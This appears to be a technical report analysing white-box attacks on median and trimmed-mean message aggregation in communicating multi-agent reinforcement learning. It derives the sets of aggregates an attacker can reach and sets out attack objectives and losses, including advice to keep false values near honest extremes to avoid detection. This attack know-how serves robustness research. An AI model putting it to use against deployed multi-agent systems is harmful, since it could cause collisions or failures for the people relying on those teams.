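# White-box message attacks on median and trimmed-mean aggregation in communicating multi-agent reinforcement learning

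## Background: team messages, robust aggregators and what the attacker knows

Multi-agent reinforcement learning uses rewards to train several agents to act in the same environment. In cooperative tasks, the agents share a goal, but each usually observes only part of the environment, such as the area within range of a robot's sensors. Many systems therefore let the agents exchange messages before they act. These messages are vectors of numbers, and the agents often learn what to put in them while they learn how to act.

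Corrupted messages can mislead a team that relies on them. An intruder may hack one agent's device or alter its messages in transit. One precaution, taken from robust statistics, is for the receiving agent to combine messages with a median or a trimmed mean instead of an ordinary average, so that a few extreme values have little effect. But an attacker may know which rule the agent uses, and may even have a copy of its neural network and choose messages accordingly.

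### One decision step

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, built CommNet, a simple system of this kind. At each time step, a small neural network called an encoder turns each agent's view into a hidden vector. Each agent then receives the average of its teammates' vectors, and another network layer combines that average with the agent's own vector. A decoder turns the result into a probability for each possible action, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities. A survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), still treats CommNet as the foundation for later designs.

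Take one agent and call it the receiver. It gets $n$ messages $m_1,\dots,m_n$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, from $n$ senders. Of these senders $h$ are honest, meaning that their messages are what their trained policies produce, and $f$ are compromised, meaning that the attacker chooses what they send, so $n = h + f$. A fixed rule $A$, the aggregator, combines the messages into a single vector $z$, the aggregate. The receiver policy $\pi$, a trained network, maps the receiver's own observation $o$ and the aggregate to an action $a$:

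$$z = A(m_1,\dots,m_n), \qquad a = \pi(o, z).$$

If the policy outputs probabilities, the simplest choice for $a$ is the most probable action. In a team of $N$ agents that all message one another, $n = N-1$ because CommNet leaves the receiver's own vector out of the average.

Actual systems are more complicated than this. When CommNet runs several rounds of exchange within one time step, a false message in the first round alters the vectors that honest agents send in the second. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) added a gate that lets each agent choose to stay silent. Its formula sets a silent agent's vector to zero but still counts the agent in the divisor, so silence is equivalent to sending a message of zeros. A median that followed the same convention would include those zeros along with the real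 messages.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

All three aggregators work on each coordinate separately. For coordinate $k$, write the received values in rising order as $m_{(1),k} \le \dots \le m_{(n),k}$. The mean is

$$z_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_{(i),k}.$$

The coordinate-wise median is the middle value, $z_k = m_{((n+1)/2),k}$, when $n$ is odd. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest values and averages the rest:

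$$z_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} m_{(i),k}, \qquad 0 \le b < n/2.$$

With $b=0$ this is the ordinary mean, and with $n$ odd and $b=(n-1)/2$ it is the median. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the trim as a fraction $\beta$ of the inputs instead of a count. A fraction works better for a team whose size changes during an episode, since a fixed $b=2$ would require removing four messages even on a step when only three arrive.

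For even $n$ there are two middle values. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) averages them, while *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) takes the lower one, at position $\lceil n/2 \rceil$. Anyone computing an attack on a real system has to know which convention its code follows.

Because the median is computed separately for each coordinate, it can be a message that nobody sent. For example, if three senders send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0).

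Suppose five honest senders have values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in one coordinate, and an attacker takes over the sender of 0.2. The table shows the aggregate before the attack, when the attacker sends 100, and when it sends 0.7, which is much less conspicuous.

| Aggregator | All honest | 0.2 becomes 100 | 0.2 becomes 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.32 | 20.28 | 0.42 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
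| Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The value 100 moves the mean far from its honest value but barely moves the median or the trimmed mean. The value 0.7 leaves these robust rules with almost no advantage, and the trimmed mean moves slightly further from its honest value than the mean does.

### The breakdown point

The usual measure of an aggregator's robustness is its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of inputs that an attacker must corrupt to push the aggregate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is $1/n$, because the aggregate changes linearly with each message and so one corrupted message is enough. For the trimmed mean it is $(b+1)/n$, because the rule discards up to $b$ huge values but includes the next one in the average. For the median it is 1/2, the highest value possible, because no rule could identify the honest inputs if the corrupted ones outnumbered them.

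These values, from Chen and colleagues, assume that the attacker adds corrupted inputs to the honest ones. If the attacker instead takes over existing senders, the fraction needed to break the median is slightly above half when the number of messages is odd. In the example with five messages, one corrupted message breaks the mean, two break the trimmed mean with $b=1$, and three break the median.

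Below the breakdown point, the aggregate stays bounded however extreme the corrupted messages are, though the range the attacker can reach depends on the honest messages. A bounded change in the aggregate can still cause an action flip, which is a change in the receiver's chosen action caused by the attack. Suppose the receiver in the example is a car that brakes when the coordinate exceeds 0.35. It drives on under all three aggregators when every message is honest, but brakes under all three when one sender is compromised, whether the attacker sends 100 or 0.7. This threshold is illustrative, and how often real receivers are so close to one is an empirical question. But the definition of the breakdown point does not involve $\pi$, so no breakdown point, however high, can rule out an action flip.

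An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a model's decision can change while every aggregate stays finite. They trained a graph network, which classifies each node of a graph by taking a weighted mean of its neighbours' features, and then tried every possible change of a single edge at each node. Adding one edge was enough to change the predicted class of 79.57% of the nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer, two standard datasets. All node features in such data are finite, so the aggregates were too. The network used a mean, so these results don't show how a median would have performed.

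Breakdown is also less informative when messages are bounded. If the protocol limits each message coordinate to the range from −1 to 1, and the receiver enforces the limit, then even the mean cannot move arbitrarily far. With eight messages, one compromised sender can shift it by at most 0.25. The remaining question is whether a shift of that size matters to the receiver.

Robust aggregation can also make learning worse when nobody attacks. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives an example of a skewed distribution whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26, and shows that median-based learning misses the optimum on some simple training problems even when no machine is corrupted. Team messages may well be skewed in this way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues looked at what CommNet agents send at a road junction and found many vectors close to zero, as if most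 cars had nothing to report. If one car in ten has seen a hazard, a mean keeps a tenth of its warning and a median may keep none. This is an inference from their plots, and a team trained with a median from the start might learn to send different messages.

### What the attacker can do and know

The attacker appears only after training, when the agents run with fixed weights learned in a clean simulator. In the threat model of *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), the attacker may arbitrarily rewrite up to $C$ of the messages that reach one victim at every step, where $C < (N-1)/2$, or $f < n/2$ in the notation above. The victim does not know which messages are false.

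Sun and colleagues justify limiting the attacker to a minority of channels by arguing that each further channel takes effort to hack and raises the risk of detection. A median needs this limit anyway, and a trimmed mean needs the stricter condition $f \le b$. Sun and colleagues don't limit how far a false message may lie from the true one. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) also studies an attacker who targets the messages to a single agent, but its experiments let the attacker move each message by a distance of at most 1, because larger changes are easier to notice.

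Engineers first used these aggregators with neural networks in a different setting, distributed learning, where many machines compute gradients (the directions in which to adjust a model's weights) and send them to a master machine that combines them. Yin and colleagues allow some of the machines to be "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything, know the whole system and collude. False messages in that setting corrupt the weights, and the damage can build up over training. In a deployed team, a false message can't change the weights, but it can change what the receiver does now and, through that, the situation the team faces next.

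"White-box" usually means that the attacker knows the model. When an aggregator stands between the messages and the model, it pays to be more exact about what the attacker knows:

- The aggregator, including $b$ and the convention for even $n$. With this the attacker can compute the aggregate that any full set of messages would give.
- The receiver's weights. Given these and the receiver's observation $o$, the attacker can compute which action any aggregate would lead to, before sending anything.
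- The honest messages of the current step. The median and the trimmed mean depend on where the honest values lie, so an attacker who cannot see them has to estimate them, perhaps from what the compromised senders themselves observe.

In this report, a white-box attacker knows the aggregator and the receiver's weights. That the attacker also sees the honest messages is a strong additional assumption, because it must then listen on all $n$ channels while controlling only $f$.

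The literature uses "white-box" more loosely. Sun and colleagues call an attacker white-box or black-box according to whether it knows the victim's policy, but they also apply "white-box" to an attacker that knows the victim's reward and learns from it by reinforcement learning. The attacker in Standen and colleagues' work has full access, since it computes gradients at the receiver's complete input, including messages.

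An attacker benefits from knowing the defense only if the attack takes it into account. A fixed perturbation is a corrupted message generated without regard to the defense, such as random noise or an extreme constant. Sun and colleagues use several of these, including random messages within the valid range. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. Sun and colleagues give the example of a victim that moves toward the average of the coordinates it receives and an attacker that learns to send extreme coordinates.

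The difference is clearer with a median in place of that average. An extreme constant pushes each coordinate of the median as far as one message can, but it pushes every coordinate in the same direction, whether or not that direction changes the action. With $d$ coordinates there are $2^d$ combinations of up and down, and an attacker who knows $\pi$ can search for a harmful one, or for a harmful value in between. Resisting large constants is therefore a fairly weak test of a defense.

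### The benchmarks

Four families of simulated tasks supply most of the relevant measurements.

In Traffic Junction, cars enter a grid of crossing roads at random, follow set routes, and choose only between gas and brake at each step. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' main version, each car sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it. The penalty for a collision is 10 points, and the penalty for delay grows slightly with every step. An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if there is even one collision.

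In Predator-Prey, agents that can see only a short distance search for prey and tell one another what they find. The game differs considerably between papers. Singh and colleagues use one stationary prey, *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) uses three that move faster than the predators, and Standen and colleagues use six that move at random.

In FoodCollector, a task from Sun and colleagues, nine agents look for food of their own colour. They lose points for every step on which any of that food is left, and they report the position of any food that belongs to a teammate. The receiver concatenates all the messages and feeds them into its network without taking a mean or median, so results from this task are only indirect evidence about robust aggregators.

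*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) assigns a separate agent to each unit in a StarCraft II skirmish. Each agent acts on what lies within its unit's sight range, and SMAC scores the team by its win rate against the game's scripted AI. SMAC has no message channel, so researchers who study communication add one.

A team that does not communicate is a useful baseline for any of these tasks. Yin and colleagues remark that a rule that always outputs zero is useless, even though corrupted messages cannot affect it. A receiver that ignores its teammates is equally safe from them. On Traffic Junction, *TarMAC* (2018) reports success rates without communication of 84.9% on the easy version and 74.1% on the hard one, while CommNet reaches 99.7% and 78.9%. An attack that lowered CommNet's success rate on the hard version by five percentage points would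 therefore leave the team no better than one trained without messages.

Team size also matters because it determines how many compromised senders still count as a minority. The last column of this table follows from $f < n/2$, assuming the receiver gets one message from each teammate.

| Task | Agents | Messages $n$ | Largest minority $f$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic Junction, Sukhbaatar and colleagues | up to 10 | up to 9 | 4 |
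| Predator-Prey on a 10 × 10 grid, Singh and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Predator-Prey, Standen and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| FoodCollector | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| SMAC, 5 marines against 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| SMAC, 27 marines against 30 | 27 | 26 | 12 |

In a team of three, each agent receives two messages, so one compromised sender supplies half of the receiver's input. If the median averages the two middle values, the median of two messages is their mean, so a three-agent task cannot show whether using the median protects the receiver.

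## Which aggregates the attacker can still produce

Even below the breakdown point, an attacker can choose among many finite aggregates. The reachable set is the set of all aggregates the attacker can produce, given the honest messages and the number of compromised senders. Teammates' messages influence the receiver policy only through the aggregate, so an attacker that knows this set can first search it for the most harmful aggregate and then work out which messages to send.

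*Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2023) studies clients, such as hospitals, that train models on their own data and combine one another's models by a median or trimmed mean. Dishonest clients first calculate which combined model they want a rival to end up with, then construct the false models that produce it. The arithmetic is the same for model weights and for messages.

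### The median

For a single coordinate and odd $n$, the median is the $r$-th smallest received value, where $r=(n+1)/2$. The sorted honest values are $x_1 \le \dots \le x_h$, and we assume $h > f$.

If every compromised sender sends a value above $x_h$, the honest values fill the first $h$ places in the sorted list, and the median is $x_r$. If they all send values below $x_1$, those values fill the first $f$ places, and the median is $x_{r-f}$. Both honest values exist because $n$ is odd and $h>f$, so $r \le h$ and $r-f \ge 1$.

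The attacker can place the median at any value $t$ between these two by having all compromised senders send $t$. At most $r-1$ honest values are smaller than $t$, because $x_r \ge t$. At most $n-r$ are larger, because $x_{r-f} \le t$ and only $h-(r-f) = n-r$ honest values come after $x_{r-f}$. So the $r$-th smallest value is $t$.

The attacker can't reach anything else. Whatever it sends, at least $r$ honest values are no larger than $x_r$, so the $r$-th smallest received value can't exceed $x_r$. Similarly, $n-r+1$ honest values are at least $x_{r-f}$, which leaves at most $r-1$ received values below it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, prove the same bounds by counting, for all the positions in the sorted list that a trimmed mean keeps. The reachable interval for the median is therefore exactly

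$$[\,x_{r-f},\; x_r\,].$$

The attacker can get the achievable median closest to its target $t$ without seeing the honest messages. If all compromised senders send $t$, the median is $t$ when $t$ lies in the interval and the nearer endpoint otherwise. An attacker that sees the honest messages also knows in advance which of these will happen.

For even $n$, the result depends on how the code defines the median. If the code takes the lower middle value, the same proof works with $r=n/2$. If it averages the two middle values, the interval runs from the average of $x_{n/2-f}$ and $x_{n/2-f+1}$ to the average of $x_{n/2}$ and $x_{n/2+1}$. Jia and colleagues show how to produce any target $t$ in this interval, though sending $t$ itself doesn't always work. Near the upper end, one compromised sender sends $2t - x_{n/2}$ and the others send values above every honest one. The two middle values are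 then $x_{n/2}$ and $2t-x_{n/2}$, which average to $t$.

### The trimmed mean

Now suppose that the receiver trims $b$ values from each end and that $f \le b$. Let all compromised values go to plus infinity. The receiver discards them, along with the $b-f$ largest honest values and the $b$ smallest. Letting them go to minus infinity does the reverse. The averages of what remains are the two endpoints:

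$$U = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} x_i, \qquad L = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b-f+1}^{n-b-f} x_i .$$

Raising one received value never lowers any entry of the sorted list, so no choice of messages can move the trimmed mean above $U$ or below $L$. If the attacker raises all compromised values together from below $x_1$ to above $x_h$, the sorted entries change continuously, even when two values swap places. The trimmed mean therefore changes continuously from $L$ to $U$, so the attacker can produce every value in between.

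This proof uses infinite values only for convenience. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) points out that any values beyond the honest maximum or minimum have the same effect, and its attack stays close to those extremes to avoid detection. If the attacker can't see the honest values, it computes the mean and standard deviation of what its own compromised machines would have sent, then sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean. If values are normally distributed and 20 of 100 machines are compromised, this exceeds the honest maximum with a probability between 0.898 and 0.998. An attacker with one compromised sender in a small team can't estimate a standard deviation from a single message, so it would need past messages or have to send a more conspicuous value.

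Hitting a precise target inside the interval takes more information with a trimmed mean than with a median. When $f=b=1$ and the false value $m$ lies within the honest range, the aggregate is

$$z = \frac{m + x_2 + \dots + x_{h-1}}{n-2}.$$

To get $z=t$, the attacker must send $m = (n-2)t - (x_2+\dots+x_{h-1})$, which depends on the honest values.

### From intervals to a box

Both aggregators work on each coordinate separately, so an attacker that can freely choose every coordinate of its messages can set each coordinate of the aggregate to any point in its interval, independently of the others. The reachable set is therefore the full box with these intervals as sides, including the corners, where every coordinate is at an endpoint of its interval.

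Suppose a receiver gets five messages of two numbers each. Four honest senders send (0, 0.6), (1, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 0.3). The attacker controls the fifth sender, which would have sent (2, 0.5) without the attack. Here $r=3$, so in each coordinate the attacker can move the median anywhere between the second and third smallest honest values.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest values, sorted | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1 |
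| Median without an attack | 2 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean ($b=1$) without an attack | 2 | 0.467 |
| Reachable medians | 1 to 3 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Reachable trimmed means ($b=1$) | 1.33 to 2.67 | 0.3 to 0.633 |

The attacker can produce the aggregate (2.5, 0.4), for instance, by sending (2.5, 0.4) to a receiver that uses the median or (3.5, 0.3) to one that uses the trimmed mean. The receiver's policy determines whether this aggregate changes its action.

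The trimmed mean gives the attacker less room than the median in the first coordinate but more in the second. With four honest values and one compromised sender, the attacker can move the median within an interval of width $x_3-x_2$ and the trimmed mean within one of width $(x_4-x_1)/3$. The median's interval is therefore narrower when the gap between the two middle honest values is less than a third of the honest range. That gap is half the range in the first coordinate, because the honest senders split into a low pair and a high pair, and 30% of the range in the second.

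The medians the attacker can produce also depend on which sender it takes over. The fifth sender's honest message was the middle value in both coordinates, so losing it left a gap around the honest median. If the attacker had instead taken over the sender of (0, 0.6), the remaining honest values would have been 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first coordinate and 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1 in the second. The box of possible medians would have shrunk to [2, 3] × [0.3, 0.5], a third of its former area, and the attacker could have moved the median only up in the first coordinate and only down in the second.

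### Limits on the messages

A range limit shrinks the box only if it stops the attacker from reaching the honest values that determine the endpoints. For example, if the receiver clips every message to between 0 and 4 in the first coordinate and between 0 and 1 in the second, both boxes stay the same, because the attacker can still send values as extreme as any honest one.

Limiting how far a false message may lie from the true one can restrict the attacker more. If Standen and colleagues' limit of 1 applies to each coordinate separately, the compromised sender can send between 1 and 3 in the first coordinate. The median's interval is unchanged, but the trimmed mean's shrinks from [1.33, 2.67] to [1.67, 2.33]. If the limit applies to straight-line distance instead, a larger change in one coordinate leaves less room for change in the other, so the reachable set is no longer a box. For example,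 the median (1, 0.3) is just out of reach, because producing it requires a message at least 1.02 away from the true message, (2, 0.5).

Range limits help the ordinary mean much more. With the clipping described above, the mean's box is [1.6, 2.4] × [0.38, 0.58], which lies inside the boxes of both robust aggregators. For these messages, clipping and averaging therefore leaves the attacker less room than using a median or trimmed mean. When honest values occupy only a small part of the permitted range, the robust aggregators leave less room, because their intervals depend on the honest values while the mean's interval depends on the permitted range.

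*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in distributed training. Ten agents jointly trained a digit classifier, each with examples of only one digit, and one agent had false labels. Five robust aggregators, including the trimmed mean, did worse than a weighted mean on one of the two communication networks tested. False labels do only bounded damage to the model an agent sends, much as clipping bounds a message. The agents' data also differed about as much as possible. The experiment concerns errors that accumulate during training, so it supports the comparison only by analogy.

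### How the box grows

The median's interval spans $f+1$ consecutive honest values. Each additional compromised sender widens it by one gap between neighboring honest values and, if it replaces an honest sender, also removes a value that constrained the median. In the worst case with an honest majority, $h=f+1$, the interval covers the entire honest range from $x_1$ to $x_h$.

For the trimmed mean, the width $U-L$ is an average of differences $x_i - x_{i-f}$ between honest values $f$ places apart. If the receiver trims $b=f$ values from each end, the width is at most $f/(n-2f)$ times the honest range. Peng and colleagues use a bound of the same form. They measure how far an aggregate can lie from some weighted average of the honest inputs, relative to the spread of those inputs. For the trimmed mean, this ratio grows in proportion to $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of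 corrupted inputs. This expression is 0.125 at $\delta=0.1$, 0.33 at 0.2 and 2 at 0.4, so the bound loosens quickly as $\delta$ approaches one half.

The table uses evenly spaced honest values as a reference case because the median and the trimmed mean then have intervals of equal width. It assumes nine messages, as in the largest Traffic Junction teams, and gives each width as a fraction of the honest range. For the mean, it also assumes that the receiver clips messages to that range.

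| Compromised $f$ | Honest $h$ | Median, or trimmed mean with $b=f$ | Mean with clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

These fractions multiply the honest range, so disagreement among honest senders matters as much as their number. If all honest senders agree on a coordinate, both robust intervals shrink to a single point and the attacker can't influence it. Suppose that in a team of cars, seven honest senders report 0 for "hazard ahead" and one reports 1. A single compromised sender can't move the median from 0, but it can put the trimmed mean with $b=1$ anywhere from 0 to 1/7. The attacker can shift the aggregate most when teammates observe different things, which is also when they have the most reason to communicate.

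### Aggregates outside the honest messages' convex hull

The convex hull of a set of messages consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. In the two-coordinate example, the hull of the four honest messages is a quadrilateral, and both boxes lie inside it. With more coordinates, the median can lie outside the hull even if nobody attacks. For example, the median of the messages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is the origin, which is outside their hull because the coordinates of every weighted average of them add up to 1.

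Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, use a similar example to show why a group of computers can't safely agree on a vector one coordinate at a time. Three honest computers hold the probability distributions (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). If they agree on each coordinate separately, they may end up with (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which isn't a probability distribution because it adds up to 1/2. Similarly, if agents sent messages describing where they believed the prey was, their teammates could receive an aggregate that doesn't correspond to any belief.

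When two compromised senders join the three honest ones whose median was the origin, $n=5$ and $r=3$. Each coordinate's interval then runs from the smallest honest value to the largest, so the attacker can produce any aggregate in the cube from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Suppose that honest agents always send messages with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The median of five such messages can contain at most one 1, because a coordinate's median is 1 only if at least three senders put a 1 there. The receiver would never have received the aggregate (1, 1, 1) in clean training, and that training would not have determined how its network responds to it.

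Lying outside the hull is only a rough sign that an aggregate is unfamiliar. A team that trained with a median will have seen some medians outside the hull, including (0, 0, 0) in this example, but a team that switched from a mean to a median after training may not have. Points inside the hull can also be unfamiliar to the receiver.

A rule that always stays inside the honest hull needs many senders. If one of $n$ senders is compromised, the receiver doesn't know which message is false, so a safe aggregate must lie in the hull of every group of $n-1$ messages. Vaidya and Garg consider $d+1$ senders, of which $d$ each send a different $d$-coordinate vector with one 1 and zeros elsewhere and the last sends all zeros, so these hulls have no point in common. In general, their argument requires $n \ge (d+1)f+1$ senders to withstand $f$ compromised ones. With 50-coordinate messages, withstanding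 one compromised sender therefore takes at least 52 senders. They derive this for computers that must all agree on the same vector, but this part of the argument also applies to a single receiver.

Cambus and Melnyk (2023), in *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, require only that the output lie in the smallest box containing all honest vectors, which they call the trusted box. Their algorithm can meet this condition with any number of coordinates if fewer than a third of the participants are corrupt. The median with $f<h$ and the trimmed mean with $f \le b$ meet it too, because the endpoints of their intervals are honest values or averages of honest values. In the two-coordinate example, the trusted box is [0, 4] × [0, 1], much larger than the region the attacker can reach.

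*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) proves that any rule that guarantees an output in the trusted box has to ignore extremes in some way. In each coordinate, the output must lie between the $(f+1)$-th smallest and the $(f+1)$-th largest received value. If it exceeded $n-f$ of the received values, those might be all the honest ones, and the output would then be outside the trusted box. The same argument gives the lower bound.

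### Several rounds of messages

The box describes a single exchange, with the honest messages fixed. In a system with several rounds, such as CommNet, honest agents pass on aggregates that the attacker has altered, so the endpoints of the second round's intervals depend on what the attacker did in the first.

A one-round calculation can miss most of what an attacker can do over two rounds. Suppose the five senders of the running example first exchange their first coordinates, with each honest sender including its own value, so that all of them compute the same median $u$. The attacker can put $u$ anywhere from 1 to 3. In the second round, each honest sender sends $(u, 4-u)$ to the receiver, which takes the median again. Without an attack, $u=2$ and all four honest senders send (2, 2). If we treated these messages as fixed, we would calculate a reachable set of one point and wrongly conclude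 that the attacker was powerless. But by choosing $u$ in the first round, the attacker can deliver any point on the line segment from (1, 3) to (3, 1). This set isn't a box, and the smallest box around it, [1, 3] × [1, 3], includes points such as (1, 1) that the attacker can't reach.

The attacker can reach these aggregates if it may send different values to different agents, as the cheating clients of Jia and colleagues do. It gives two honest senders $u=1$ and the other two $u=3$. This makes the honest senders disagree in the second round, where their messages are (1, 3), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 1), and the attacker can then move the median anywhere in [1, 3] × [1, 3]. Cambus and Melnyk block this by requiring reliable broadcast, a protocol which ensures that honest participants never accept different versions of the same message.

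If honest agents pass on their medians unchanged over several rounds, every new value stays between the previous honest extremes, so honest values remain within a fixed box. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) redraws this box each round around the vectors that honest participants computed in the previous round. Communicating agents in reinforcement learning, however, pass each aggregate through a trained layer before sending anything, so their values need not stay in the box. If the honest senders in the example sent $(10u, 40-10u)$, the segment would be ten times as long. Chen and colleagues describe the same mechanism in graph networks as a cascading failure, in which an attack first corrupts a node's neighbours, and their altered vectors then corrupt the node.

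Forwarding original messages instead of aggregates creates a different problem by changing how many compromised senders each receiver hears from. Bhowmick, Shabbir and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Attack-Resilient Multi-Agent Flocking Control Using Graph Neural Networks*, have moving agents take one median over their neighbours' states and further medians over the states of more distant agents. They argue that if every agent has an honest majority among its direct neighbours, it also has one among its neighbours' neighbours, so its aggregates stay bounded. That holds if the receiver counts an agent once for every path by which its state arrives, but it can fail if the receiver counts each agent only once. Suppose three neighbours all hear from the same two honest agents, and each also hears from a different compromised agent. Every neighbour has an honest majority, but the combined list contains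 two honest agents and three compromised ones, so the second median is unbounded.

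## Attack objectives: moving the aggregate, changing the action, lowering the return

An attacker that knows which aggregates it can produce must still choose which one to aim for. It might try to move the aggregate as far as possible from its honest value, change the receiver's action, or lower the team's return, which is the total reward of an episode. An attack that works well for one of these objectives can be useless for another.

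### Three optimization problems

Let $z_0$ be the aggregate the receiver would get without an attack, $a_0$ the action it would then take, and $\mathcal{R}$ the reachable set. To move the aggregate as far as possible, the attacker solves

$$\max_{z\in\mathcal{R}} \; \lVert z - z_0 \rVert .$$

Some attacks on federated learning maximize how far the aggregate moves. This problem doesn't involve the receiver's policy, so the attacker can solve it without knowing the receiver's weights.

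To change the action, the attacker has to use those weights. Let $\ell_a(o,z)$ be the score, or logit, that the receiver's network gives action $a$. The receiver takes the action with the highest score, and the attacker solves

$$\max_{z\in\mathcal{R}} \; \Big[ \max_{a\neq a_0} \ell_a(o,z) - \ell_{a_0}(o,z) \Big].$$

An action flip is possible if this maximum is positive and impossible if it is negative.

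The return depends on a whole episode, so the attacker has to choose a rule $\mu$ that determines its messages at every step:

$$\min_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad z_t \in \mathcal{R}_t \text{ for every } t,$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$. The reachable set now has a time index because an attack at one step changes what honest agents later see and send.

In the running example, the median without an attack is (2, 0.5), and one compromised sender can move it anywhere in the box [1, 3] × [0.3, 0.6]. Suppose the receiver is a car that uses only the second coordinate, $y$. It goes if $10(y-0.55) > 0$ and otherwise stops.

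| Aggregate | Distance from (2, 0.5) | $10(y-0.55)$ | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0.5), no attack | 0 | −0.5 | stop |
| (1, 0.3) or (3, 0.3) | 1.02 | −2.5 | stop |
| (1, 0.6) or (3, 0.6) | 1.005 | 0.5 | go |
| (2, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.5 | go |

The attack that moves the median farthest leaves the car stopped and makes its policy more confident in stopping. Moving the median a tenth as far, to (2, 0.6), makes the car go. The compromised sender can do this by sending (2, 0.6) instead of its true message, (2, 0.5).

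If the receiver uses the trimmed mean with $b=1$, all four corners of the reachable box are the same distance, 0.69, from the honest aggregate. Only two of them make the car go, and an attacker that maximizes distance has no reason to prefer these harmful corners. To flip the action, the compromised sender must send a second coordinate above 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the median.

Whether the flip lowers the return depends on the traffic. If another car is crossing, going causes a collision. If the road is clear, going only saves time, so the attack helps the team.

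Larger perturbations can still do more damage on average. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an attack that uses a learned estimate of future reward to choose the size of each perturbation. In its experiments on a fixed agent, lowering the target for how much reward the attack should preserve led to larger perturbations and lower returns. An attack's effect also depends on the perturbation's direction, which alone determines the outcome in the example.

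### Flipping an action too early

Even when every flip is harmful, flipping as many actions as possible may not do the most damage. Suppose a robot has to choose between two corridors. The left one is worth 5 points. The right one leads to a second choice, where the robot would normally take an option worth 10 points but could take one worth nothing. Without an attack, the robot goes right and earns 10 points. If an attacker flips the first choice, the robot goes left and earns 5. If the attacker flips only the second choice, the robot earns nothing.

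The robot's own value estimates don't show this, because they are calculated as if nobody will attack later. They are 10 for going right and 5 for going left, so left looks like the worse action.

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use small decision trees to analyze four common ways of attacking an agent's observations: making its best action less likely, making its worst action more likely, minimizing the estimated value of its action, and changing its action probabilities as much as possible. They prove that an attacker can solve any of these problems exactly and still miss the attack that lowers the return most. The proofs show only that such cases exist, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these methods often work well in practice. The methods also take much less computation than training an attacker on the return of whole episodes.

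### Losses for discrete actions

An attacker that uses gradients needs a loss, a smooth function of the aggregate that measures how close the attack is to succeeding. Let $p_a = e^{\ell_a}/\sum_b e^{\ell_b}$ be the softmax probability of action $a$, where $\ell_a$ is the network's score for that action.

The most common choice comes from image classification, where an attacker maximizes the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_c$ for the correct label $c$. A policy has no correct label, so, as *Gimitest* (2026) explains, Huang and colleagues adapted the method in 2017 by assuming that the attacked policy was optimal and treating its preferred action as the label. The attacker then maximizes

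$$L_{\text{untargeted}} = -\log p_{a_0},$$

which makes the original action less likely without favoring any particular replacement.

This loss works poorly against a confident receiver. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient, which in the notation used here is

$$\nabla L_{\text{untargeted}} = -(1-p_{a_0})\nabla \ell_{a_0} + \sum_{a\neq a_0} p_a \nabla \ell_a .$$

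When $p_{a_0}$ is close to 1, every coefficient is close to zero, and a computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a harmful aggregate is nearby.

The logit margin avoids this problem by comparing the scores directly:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{a\neq a_0}\ell_a - \ell_{a_0}.$$

This is the quantity in the action problem above, and its gradient doesn't shrink merely because the probabilities have become extreme.

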